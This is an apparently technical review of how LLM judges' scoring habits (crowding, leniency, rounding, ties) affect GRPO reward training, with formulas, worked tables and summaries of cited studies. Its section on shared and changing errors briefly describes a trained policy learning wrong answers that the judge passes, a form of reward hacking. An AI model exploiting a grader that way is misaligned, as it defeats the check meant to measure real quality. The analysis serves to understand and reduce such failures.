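*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models before and after alignment training. The models scored translations from 0 to 9. Their scores were spread out before the training and crowded around 8 afterward. The pattern after training was similar for several languages, even though the pattern of human scores differed between those languages.

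The researchers measured crowding by *kurtosis*, which is 0 for a normal curve and higher for a sharper peak with more outliers. For English-to-German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 to 128, while that of the human scores was 1.48. Kurtosis rose in all 12 grammar correction tests but in only 15 of the 28 translation tests, including all seven for Gemma and one for Qwen.

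The comparison has two other problems. Before alignment training, the models may have spread their scores out because they didn't understand the task. Their scores correlated better with human scores after the training in 24 of the 28 translation tests. The training also combined two stages, one for following instructions and one for pleasing people, so the results can't show which caused the crowding. Comparing models between those stages would help.

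Tjuatja and colleagues found that the chat versions of the older Llama 2 models, which had gone through preference training, were less affected by leading questions than the base versions but usually more affected by typos. These results don't fit well with the simple explanation that preference training makes models agreeable.

### Favorite numbers

A model produces a score by assigning a probability to each possible number, and some numbers may be more likely than others regardless of the question. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this by asking five small open models for random numbers. An unbiased model would choose each number equally often. Llama and Prometheus favored the highest numbers, Gemma favored both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral often favored 1. These preferences changed with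 the range and when the prompt first described a grading task.

To correct a judge's scores, the researchers multiplied the probability of each score *y* by

$$\left(\frac{U(y)}{P(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

and then rescaled the results to add up to 1. *U*(*y*) is the probability of *y* if all scores were equally likely, and *P*(*y*) is its probability when the model picks at random. The strength *λ* came from a set of examples with known scores. Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 picks 3 with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2. At full strength (*λ* = 1), the correction halves the weight of a 3.

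With the task description included, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain for sentence similarity came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

The correction hardly helped with ratings of helpfulness, where the average correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Four of the five models gave most responses a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the most common human score was 4. These models did not tend to pick 3 when choosing numbers at random, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely. A bias toward certain numbers therefore can't explain why the scores cluster at 3, and this kind of clustering matters most for a judge of open-ended answers.

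### Why a careful rater gives middle scores

A rater can crowd the middle of the scale without having any bad habit. Suppose a judge's impression of a response is *x*, and responses of this kind typically deserve a score of *m*. If quality and the errors in the impression both follow normal curves, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

$$\hat q = w x + (1-w)m, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

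Here *σ<sub>q</sub>*² is the variance in quality between responses, and *σ<sub>e</sub>*² is the variance of the errors. The weight *w* is close to 1 when the evidence is good and close to 0 when it is poor.

If the typical score is 3, the impression is 5 and the weight is 0.25, the best estimate is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.5. An impression of 4 becomes 3.25 and an impression of 2 becomes 2.75. A judge limited to whole numbers would therefore give a 3 whether its impression was 2, 3 or 4. A weight of 0.25 means that the error variance is three times the quality variance. If the quality variance is 1, reporting the raw impression gives an average squared error of 3, and the cautious estimate reduces this to 0.75 before rounding.

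Caution moves a judge's scores toward the typical score, which may not be the middle of the scale. If the judge's estimate of the typical score is correct, the average stays the same, so caution alone can't produce leniency.

A judge that relies partly on its idea of a typical response can be lenient if that idea is mistaken. Suppose responses average 3, but the judge has learned from generous appraisals to expect a 4. If it gives the response itself a weight of 0.25, its ratings will average 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.75. With a weight of 0.9, they will average 3.1. This would explain why GPT-5-mini was lenient toward chief executives, for whom it had only a name, but not toward typists, whose results it could see.

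### How to tell caution from habit

Changing the quality of the evidence can help show whether a rater avoids extreme scores out of caution or fixed habit, because only a cautious rater should spread its scores out when it learns more. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine models this way by having them estimate quantities such as the relative length of two lines. Like people, some models pulled their estimates toward the middle of the range. A fixed habit could also explain this, so the researchers blurred the images or gave the models more information about what was typical. Either change should make a rational observer rely more on the typical value, and the more accurate models generally did so.

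Evidence that models are cautious is weaker for grading than for line estimation. Two recent models hardly changed their novelty ratings of research ideas after seeing closely related earlier papers. A cautious rater should have lowered more of the ratings, unless it already knew about the earlier work or considered it irrelevant.

When GPT-5 scored clock drawings for Zhang and colleagues, it gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings that deserved one. A rough signal detection calculation suggests that a rater equally able to tell the 0s from the 1s could have classified about 80% of each correctly. Giving so few 0s could still be partly reasonable, because unrecognizable clocks are probably much rarer in ordinary screening than in that sample.

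Changing only the scale while keeping the evidence the same is a cleaner test. GPT-5-mini's ratings of typists were nearly Bayesian on a scale from 0 to 100, but more than half were 3s when the scale had ordinary appraisal labels. Reversing the numbers on a scale also changes scores by more than repeating the same rating does, and caution about the work doesn't explain either result.

Different judges' ratings also cluster at different scores on the same work. Li, Dou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses, while Mistral-Small favored 4s. The simpler explanation is that the two models use the scale differently, though they could also differ in what they treat as typical.

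The translation scores may fit the caution account, even though Sato and colleagues found less crowding for Nepali and Sinhala, which models see less often in training, than for German. If the models understood Nepali and Sinhala worse, caution should have produced more crowding in those languages. But after alignment training, the models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.35 to 0.52 for Nepali and Sinhala and 0.08 to 0.38 for German. Across the translation tests, more crowded scores correlated less with human scores. Sato and colleagues think that crowding made the scores less accurate, but a rater that can't tell the translations apart will also crowd its scores.

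A judge model loses some information when it reduces its probabilities for each score to a single score. If one response has a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, and another has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, the most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.1 and 4.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the average consistently worked better than the most likely score. At least some tied scores therefore hide differences in the judge's probabilities.

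Research on models' internals also supports distinguishing a model's opinion from the score it gives. Möller and Ostermann (2026) found that several open models use the same internal components to judge quality across different tasks, even though their verdicts change with the output format. In some of the models, disabling these components destroyed the ability to judge but left general knowledge intact.

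### Human causes that models may lack

Some explanations for human ratings depend on the rater's circumstances. A supervisor may give a generous rating to avoid an argument, or because a low one would cost a colleague money. Survey respondents may agree out of deference to the person asking. A language model judge doesn't have to work beside the model it grades, and there is little evidence that the consequences for that model affect its ratings.

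Fatigue has no clear counterpart in models either. People tire as they grade one essay after another, but a model that grades each response in a separate call carries nothing over from earlier ones. Grading many responses in one long prompt could cause problems that look like fatigue, but for a different reason. People also fall back on easy answers when they don't want to think. The closest equivalent for a model is a low reasoning setting, which made little difference in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests.

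Human motives could still influence a judge through the training text. Managers who dread confrontation write mild appraisals, and a model trained on many such appraisals may write mild ones too. If so, telling the judge that nobody will see its ratings would not make it stricter, because its mildness would come from imitating the text rather than from concern about who sees the ratings.

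## What does reinforcement learning do with a biased score?

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, so a rating habit that shifts every score in the group by the same amount has no effect on the policy. A small worked example shows which other habits cancel out.

### One group of four responses

Suppose a policy writes four responses to the same prompt, with true qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. An accurate judge gives exactly these scores. Their mean is 5, so their distances from the mean are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Dividing these by the standard deviation, √5 or about 2.24, gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Some systems, including the one in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), use the sample standard deviation instead, which would make the outer two advantages −1.16 and 1.16 but keep all four in the same proportions.

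The table shows how various habits affect these four responses, which are listed from worst to best. The last column is for algorithms that subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, like the one Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

| What the judge does | Scores | Advantages with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores accurately | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
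| Adds 2 to every score | 4, 6, 8, 10 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| Halves all distances | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Adds 4, but can't go above 10 | 6, 8, 10, 10 | −1.51, −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 | −2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Adds 3 to one polished response | 2, 7, 6, 8 | −1.65, 0.55, 0.11, 0.99 | −3.75, 1.25, 0.25, 2.25 |
| Rounds everything to one score | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
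| Gives one stray extra point | 6, 6, 6, 7 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 |

A little algebra explains why adding 2 or halving the distances does so little. If the judge turns a quality *q<sub>i</sub>* into a score *s<sub>i</sub>* = *a* + *c q<sub>i</sub>*, with *c* above zero, then

$$\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\text{std}(s)} = \frac{c\,(q_i-\bar q)}{c\,\text{std}(q)} = \frac{q_i-\bar q}{\text{std}(q)}$$

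Subtracting the mean removes *a*, the judge's leniency or severity. Dividing by the standard deviation removes *c*, which is how widely the judge spreads its scores. Without the division, *c* scales the update, so a judge that halves the distances between scores also halves the update.

### Which habits cancel out

Uniform leniency is harmless here, and it only has to be uniform within a group. A judge can grade legal answers harshly and poems generously, because the two are never compared with each other. A provider can even update the judge to be much harsher between two training steps. But the same judge has to grade the whole group. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B differed by 219 points out of 1,000 on average. If a developer split each group between those two judges, a response's advantage would depend heavily on which one graded it.

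Leniency becomes harmful when scores reach the top of the scale. The judge that adds 4 gives a 10 to both the response of quality 6 and the response of quality 8, so training favors them equally. The problem gets worse as the policy improves. If a later group has qualities of 6, 7, 8 and 9, the same judge gives four 10s and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. Severity causes the same problem at the bottom of the scale, probably early in training, when most responses are weak.

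Rounding can also make a harmless bias harmful. A judge with a strong central tendency might shrink the gaps between scores to a tenth of their size and give 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages if the judge can report decimals, but if it has to use whole numbers, it gives four 5s and all the advantages are zero. The policy may still change a little, because many training procedures also penalize it for moving away from the original model.

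Rounding a judge's scores can make its ranking of responses much less accurate. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, judge groups of responses on several criteria. They counted the groups in which responses that met more criteria always got higher total scores. This was true of 75.3% of the groups when they used the judge's relative probabilities of yes and no as scores, but only 31.4% when they reduced each score to a plain yes or no, which creates many ties.

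A content preference still affects training because it raises some scores in a group more than others. In the table, polish adds 3 points to the response of quality 4, which raises its advantage from −0.45 to 0.55, so training makes this below-average response more likely. The response of quality 6 gets the right score, but its advantage falls from 0.45 to 0.11 because the group's mean went up. If all four responses had been equally polished, the 3 points would have canceled out.

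The stray point in the last row shows a drawback of dividing by the standard deviation. Three responses get a 6 and one gets a 7, perhaps by chance, and the 7 has an advantage of 1.73, more than the best response got from the accurate judge. A score of 6.1 instead of 7 would have the same advantage. In a group of *G* responses, a single higher score always has an advantage of √(*G* − 1) when the others are tied, which is 5.6 for a group of 32. If neither judge's scores were divided, the 7 would have a quarter of the advantage that the best response had with the accurate judge. So the division helps when small differences in a judge's scores are accurate, and hurts when they are noise.

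Some developers discard the distances between scores and keep only their order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that replaces scores with ranks, on the grounds that a gap of 0.6 points may be meaningful for some responses and meaningless for others. Ranks remove any distortion that preserves the order, but they can't recover the order of responses that received the same score because of a ceiling or rounding.

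### When scores for several criteria are added up

When a reward is a weighted sum of scores on several criteria, a judge that gives nearly every response the same score on one of them can cancel that criterion's influence, whatever its weight.

Suppose a judge scores four responses on accuracy, with a weight of 0.8, and style, with a weight of 0.2. Their correct scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8 for accuracy and 8, 6, 4 and 2 for style. If the judge scores both correctly, the totals are 3.2, 4.4, 5.6 and 6.8, and the most accurate response wins. If the judge scores style correctly but gives accuracy scores only a tenth as far apart (4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3), the totals become 5.36, 5.12, 4.88 and 4.64. The order is reversed, and so are the advantages. Between neighboring responses, the weighted difference is now 0.16 points for accuracy (0.8 × 0.2) and 0.4 for style (0.2 × 2), so style decides the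 result despite its lower weight.

Fan and colleagues give a general rule for criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. The effective weight of criterion *k* is

$$w_k \Delta_k$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the stated weight and *Δ<sub>k</sub>* is the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. If the judge answers yes or no, *Δ<sub>k</sub>* is the share of responses it passes among those that meet the criterion, minus the share it passes among those that don't. A judge that is equally generous to both groups on one criterion adds a constant, which cancels.

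In the tax example, the weights are 3 for the correct rule, 2 for the exceptions and 1 for plain language. Suppose the judge passes 96% of answers with the correct rule and 75% of answers without it, a gap of 0.21. For the exceptions, the pass rates are 90% and 40%, and for plain language they are 95% and 5%. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives effective weights of 0.63, 1.0 and 0.9. Plain language therefore counts for more than the correct rule, although the developer gave it a third of the weight.

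In the data Fan and colleagues used, the gap for yes-or-no verdicts averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Part of this variation may be chance, because they calculated each gap from a single group of responses.

Criteria can also gain influence by moving together. For two criteria, the variance of the total is

$$w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\sigma_1\sigma_2\rho$$

where *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the scores and *ρ* is their correlation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives the version for any number of rewards. Halo raises *ρ*, so a judge with a strong halo lets its overall impression account for more of the total, and a criterion that it scores independently accounts for less.

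One remedy is to standardize the scores on each criterion within the group before adding them up, as *GDPO* (2026) does. In the example with accuracy and style, this would restore the correct order. But it would also turn a stray point on accuracy into an advantage of 1.73, which would then get 80% of the weight. Even with standardized scores, *GDPO* reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the stated weights.

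Fan and colleagues tested a more direct correction, using the true labels to rescale each criterion so that the judge's average gap was the same for all of them. The share of groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gap enlarges the judge's errors on that criterion, and some of the unequal gaps had favored the better response anyway, so equalizing the effective weights doesn't necessarily solve a problem they reveal. Limiting how much any one criterion could contribute worked better.

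### When the score itself matters

Uniform leniency matters when a developer compares scores with a fixed threshold, for example to choose which responses to train on. With a threshold of 7 and an accurate judge, the developer keeps a response of quality 8 and discards one of quality 6. If the judge adds 2 to every score, the developer keeps both.

Small changes in a pass threshold can have large effects on the pass rate. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Claude Sonnet scored reports that had missed a finding, and 95.8% of them passed at a threshold of 3 out of 5, 58.3% at 4, and none at 5. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, the threshold mattered more for absolute uses of the score than for relative ones. The pass rate fell from 53.9% at a threshold of 75% to 31.7% at 85% and 7.4% at 95%, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed for thresholds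 between 75% and 90%.

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by keeping a fixed share of responses, such as the top third. Leniency that applies equally to all responses then doesn't affect which ones are kept. But if responses to different prompts are ranked together, subjects that the judge scores too leniently will be overrepresented in the training data.

Accepting a fixed share of responses also forces errors when that share is smaller than the share of good responses. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), if a judge accepts a share *A* of all answers and a share *p* are right, it must reject at least 1 − *A*/*p* of the right ones, however accurate it is. If 60% are right and it accepts 35%, it rejects at least 42% of the right answers. For several judges in that study, accepting only 35% meant rejecting any answer they rated less than 97% likely to be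 correct, so most of the answers they rejected were ones they had rated as probably correct.

Preference pairs are less sensitive to biased scores. To build one, a developer takes two responses to the same prompt and labels the one with the higher score as preferred. Adding 2 to every score, halving the distances between scores, or making any other change that preserves their order has no effect on the labels. Ties still lose information, and a judge's content preferences can still put the wrong response first. If the developer keeps only pairs that differ by at least 2 points, a judge that gives most responses similar scores will leave very few pairs.

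### Why a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

Researchers often evaluate a reward by its accuracy, meaning how often it puts two responses in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this isn't enough. They study the *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the rewards are for responses the policy is likely to write:

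$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two responses that the policy writes to the same prompt, and *r* is the reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

If the average variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. The bound applies to both the reward used in training and the true quality of the responses, no matter how accurate the reward is.

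Making one response more likely makes the others less likely, so if all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, these changes almost cancel out and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues also show that training that starts this way can't quickly speed up. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward, yet fast with one that gets nearly every comparison wrong, if that reward singles out one good response and gives all the others the same low score.

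They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using another reward model's scores as the true quality. One reward, which ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111, improved the policy much more slowly than rewards with accuracies of around 60% to 66% and variances of up to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of these less accurate rewards worked better than training on the true quality, which had a variance of 0.256. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because with an inaccurate reward the true quality stops improving sooner and may then fall.

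This means a language model judge's crowded scores can slow training even if they are in the right order. But the main experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which spreads crowded scores back out, so training should be no slower with a judge that merely halves the distances between scores. Crowding would then harm training through ties and noise.

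Reward variance also depends on the policy. A judge may distinguish well among weak responses but give nearly the same score to all strong ones, so it could be useful early in training and much less useful later. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that judges with better judgments didn't always train better policies.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

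When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, two rates describe the judge. The *true-acceptance rate* *t* is the share of right responses it passes, and the *false-acceptance rate* *f* is the share of wrong responses it passes. A right response has an average reward of *t* and a wrong one has an average reward of *f*. Subtracting the group's mean lowers both by the same amount, so the gap between them remains *t* − *f*. After dividing by the standard deviation, the gap in advantage is

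$$\frac{t-f}{\sqrt{r(1-r)}}, \qquad r = f + (t-f)\,p$$

where *p* is the share of responses that are right and *r* is the share that the judge passes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for large groups and conclude that the sign of *t* − *f* sets the direction of learning. If it is positive, right responses become more likely. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving on average, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. In their model, a judge with a small positive difference leads to the same final policy as a perfect judge but takes longer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign, as predicted.

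Suppose a judge passes 96% of right responses and 75% of wrong ones, roughly the rates Jain and colleagues found for many judges of programming feedback. Sun and colleagues measured almost the same rates, 96% and 76%, for Doubao-2.0-Lite on their hard set of computer-use records. The difference of 0.21 is positive, so the policy should improve. If half of its responses are right, the judge passes 85.5% of them, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.35, and the gap in advantage between right and wrong responses is 0.60. A perfect judge would produce a gap of 2. At this point in training, the policy learns about 3.4 times more slowly than with a perfect judge, or 4.8 times more slowly if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

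Even uniform leniency weakens the signal here, because no score is higher than a pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid, and its difference was 0.838 − 0.465 = 0.37, nearly twice the example judge's. A judge of this ability would have a difference of about 0.41 with the best balance between the two kinds of error, so the example judge loses half of its signal to leniency.

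A lenient judge also gives every response in a group the same verdict more often, which makes all their advantages zero. If groups have eight responses, half of which are right on average, and verdicts are independent, the example judge would pass all eight or fail all eight in 29% of groups, compared with less than 1% for a perfect judge. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the size of a GRPO update for one prompt is proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, where *k* of the *G* responses pass. The update is largest when half of them pass and zero when all or none do.

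The judge's pass rate is also a poor measure of progress. If the share of right responses rises from 50% to 60%, the example judge's pass rate rises only from 85.5% to 87.6%. It could rise by the same amount if the share of right responses stayed at 50% and the wrong ones became slightly more convincing.

### Shared errors and errors that change

Rad and colleagues assume that a judge's errors are like independent coin flips, with one rate for right responses and another for wrong ones. Errors in practice are less random. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, checked 24,998 groups of eight answers to math problems, which simple programs had compared with the known solutions. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight answers then carry as much independent information as

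$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Answers to the same problem often share a format, so a program that misreads one will probably misread the others. Differences in difficulty between problems may also explain some of the correlation. Language model judges could have a similar weakness on problems they can't solve themselves, but Xin measured this correlation only for rule-based programs.

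Correlated errors aren't always worse than independent ones. If all the verdicts in a group are reversed, all the advantages change sign. If this happens to 10% of groups at random, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one, so training still goes in the right direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. The model's final score was 0.883, against 0.884 with correct rewards. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual responses instead gave 0.863, though from only two runs.

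Plesner and colleagues also show that the same error rates can have different effects. Suppose a judge passes all the wrong responses in a random 10% of groups and, independently, fails all the right ones in a random 10%. In groups with both kinds of response, the advantages are correct 81% of the time, reversed 1% of the time and zero 18% of the time. The average advantage is again 80% of the correct one, but most of the errors now leave a group with no training signal instead of pushing the policy in the wrong direction. A judge that is lenient toward every response to a difficult prompt does less harm than one that is lenient toward only some of them.

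The more serious objection is that error rates depend on what the policy writes. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can drift, in which case *t* − *f* gives only the current direction of learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic with rewards that contained consistent errors. When the reward rejected certain forms of correct answer, the models learned to avoid those forms, and this only delayed training. Accepting certain wrong answers did more damage. When near misses counted as correct, the false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, and the models stopped improving well below the level they reached with correct rewards.

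The initial error rates didn't predict these results. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the reward made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse. The errors now pushed them consistently toward answers that were too high or too low.

The same could happen to the judge with a difference of 0.21. That difference depends on the wrong responses the policy writes now, 75% of which pass. If the policy learns to write wrong responses that pass as often as right ones, 96% of the time, the difference falls to zero and the policy stops learning to be right, even though the judge hasn't changed.

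## What happens in training when a judge scores everything nearly alike?

A group of equal scores provides no training signal for GRPO. In practice, however, the scores are often only nearly equal, and they may be just one part of the reward. The effect on training then depends on what the rest of the reward measures and whether the small differences between scores are accurate.

### A judge that gave 573 of 600 plans the top score

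The clearest measured case comes from programming. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a model to write plans for solving coding problems. A second model, which stayed fixed during training, read each plan and wrote the program, and tests showed whether the program worked. The reward for a plan was

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,u$$

Here *e* is the test result and *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the plan's reasoning. The plan's usefulness, *u*, is the second model's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one, with each rate estimated from three attempts.

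The team tried two sources for *s*. The first was a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model about as large as the planner. It rated each plan from 0 to 10 against a rubric, and the team divided the rating by 10. The second was a reward model that the team trained. For each of 6,000 coding and math problems, it learned to score one sound line of reasoning above several versions with planted errors, such as a missing edge case or the wrong algorithm.

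The prompted judge gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 logged plans, and its mean score was 0.990. The other 27 plans therefore averaged about 0.78. If the judge's scores were independent, all the plans in a group of eight would get perfect scores 69% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four coding benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Tests only | Tests and prompted judge | Tests and trained reward model |
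|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.9 | 70.1 | 67.1 | 72.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 60.4 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| MBPP | 58.0 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.5 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 36.0 |
| All problems | 50.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 54.9 |

The percentages imply that there were 1,228 test problems. The policy trained with the judge solved 41 fewer of them than the one trained with the reward model. It also solved nine fewer than the one trained on tests alone, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

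The formula explains why the judge's run ended up so close to the run with tests alone. If *s* is always 1, the reward is half of *e* plus half of *u*. The success rate without a plan is the same for every plan in a group, so it cancels out of *u*. That leaves the second model's success rate with the plan, which is another measure of the same thing as *e*. The saturated judge added almost nothing, and the policy trained mostly on test results. A run with *s* fixed at 1 would have confirmed this.

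The reward model's ability to tell plans apart helped only when the reward also depended on whether the plan was useful. When Han and colleagues added the reward model's score directly, without multiplying it by *u*, the policy solved 51.6% of the problems, about the same as with the saturated judge. They suggest that a plan can read well and still leave out the constraint or edge case that the second model needs.

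The comparison used one small judge from an older generation of models, and a stronger judge might have found more faults in the plans. The result shows that a rubric in a prompt can fail to separate responses. But because the reward model had been trained on thousands of graded examples and the judge had only a prompt, the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from saturation and how much from the judge's weaker understanding of the plans.

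### Do fewer ties make better policies?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a judge's scores tie during training and compared this with the quality of the resulting policies. Their *tie rate* is the share of response pairs in a group that receive the same reward, averaged over groups:

$$\text{tie rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N}\frac{\text{tied pairs in group } g}{\text{all pairs in group } g}$$

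The *uniformity rate* is the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. Suppose six of eight responses get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The six equal responses form 15 tied pairs out of 28, so the group's tie rate is 54%. But the group isn't uniform, so it still provides a training signal for GRPO.

Only the uniformity rate counts the groups that give GRPO no training signal, since a high tie rate can occur alongside a strong signal. For example, if a pass-or-fail judge passes four of eight responses, 43% of the pairs are tied, yet this split gives the largest update. Neither rate measures whether the judge is right, so a judge that assigned random decimals would get zero, the best possible value, on both.

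The team trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own checklist of criteria. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Two policies, two subjects and two judges made eight training settings. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each trained policy on two test sets, so each change to the judge's instructions produced 16 comparisons.

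The first change replaced true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. The policies trained on ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, slightly more than the eight expected by chance. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they did better in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the smaller judge, they did better in three of eight. Extra points on the scale seem to help when the judge can use them.

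Training produced the better policies without more accurate judgments. In all four of its settings, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts, as measured by agreement with a panel of three stronger models. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers checked ratings against the panel's average rating and verdicts against its majority vote. A rating of 8 lost a tenth of a point if the panel averaged 9, while a verdict was scored as either right or wrong.

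The second change had the judge assess all the criteria in one call instead of one call per criterion. This raised the tie rate in seven of eight settings and the uniformity rate in all eight. The increases were largest with the smaller judge on science questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, so about a third of the groups gave the policy no training signal. In that setting, the policy's scores fell from 0.558 to 0.547 on one test set and from 0.516 to 0.494 on the other. Policies trained with the single call scored higher in six of the 16 comparisons.

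The results of a third change contradict the idea that fewer ties make better policies, although the earlier results fit it. By default, the judge wrote a critique of the response and then gave its verdict. The researchers reversed this order. The table shows the results with the smaller judge, with one score for each test set.

| Policy and subject | Tied pairs, critique first | Tied pairs, verdict first | Test scores, critique first | Test scores, verdict first |
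|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 36.3% | 43.7% | 0.140 and 0.266 | 0.153 and 0.275 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 32.5% | 33.9% | 0.371 and 0.302 | 0.414 and 0.346 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 38.0% | 45.5% | 0.260 and 0.313 | 0.261 and 0.324 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 26.3% | 33.6% | 0.558 and 0.516 | 0.572 and 0.528 |

When judges gave their verdict before their critique, they produced more ties in all four settings, but the policies trained with them were better in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that writes its critique first can make a mistake there and then give a verdict to match. If so, the policies trained with verdict-first judges gained more from better verdicts than they lost from the extra ties.

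An even larger difference in ties had almost no effect on test scores. When GPT-OSS-20B graded Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing a critique, 69.4% of pairs were tied and 38.8% of groups were uniform. When it wrote a critique first, the figures were 34.8% and 6.2%. The two trained policies scored within 0.002 of each other on both test sets. The tie figures cover only the first 80 steps of one run, so the gap may have closed later. Or training may have run long enough for the policy trained without critiques to catch up, since a uniform group wastes computation but doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction.

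The tie rate is therefore useful as a warning. If all the responses in a group get the same score in a third of the groups, a third of the money spent on judging is wasted. But a lower tie rate is poor evidence that one judge will train a better policy than another.

### Groups in which every response fails

Training on nearly equal scores can also reinforce bad responses. Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong. Seven score −1 and one scores −2, where any score below 0 is a failure. The mean is −1.125, so each of the seven has an advantage of 0.125, or 0.38 after division by the standard deviation. Because this advantage is positive, training makes all seven wrong responses more likely.

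Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found that 18% of the responses in one early batch were failures with a positive advantage. They propose a floor for the number that GRPO subtracts:

$$b = \max(c, \bar R)$$

Here *R̄* is the group's mean reward and *c* is the lowest reward that counts as correct. With *c* = 0, the seven failures in the example have an advantage of −1. Once the group's mean is above 0, the method works like ordinary GRPO.

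The gains were small. After training on coding tasks, the policy with the floor was right 61.7% of the time on math, compared with 60.2% for ordinary GRPO, but on new coding tasks it was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 67.1%. The floor also creates a problem when the rewards come from a judge. Because the floor is fixed, uniform leniency no longer cancels out in groups whose mean reward is below it.

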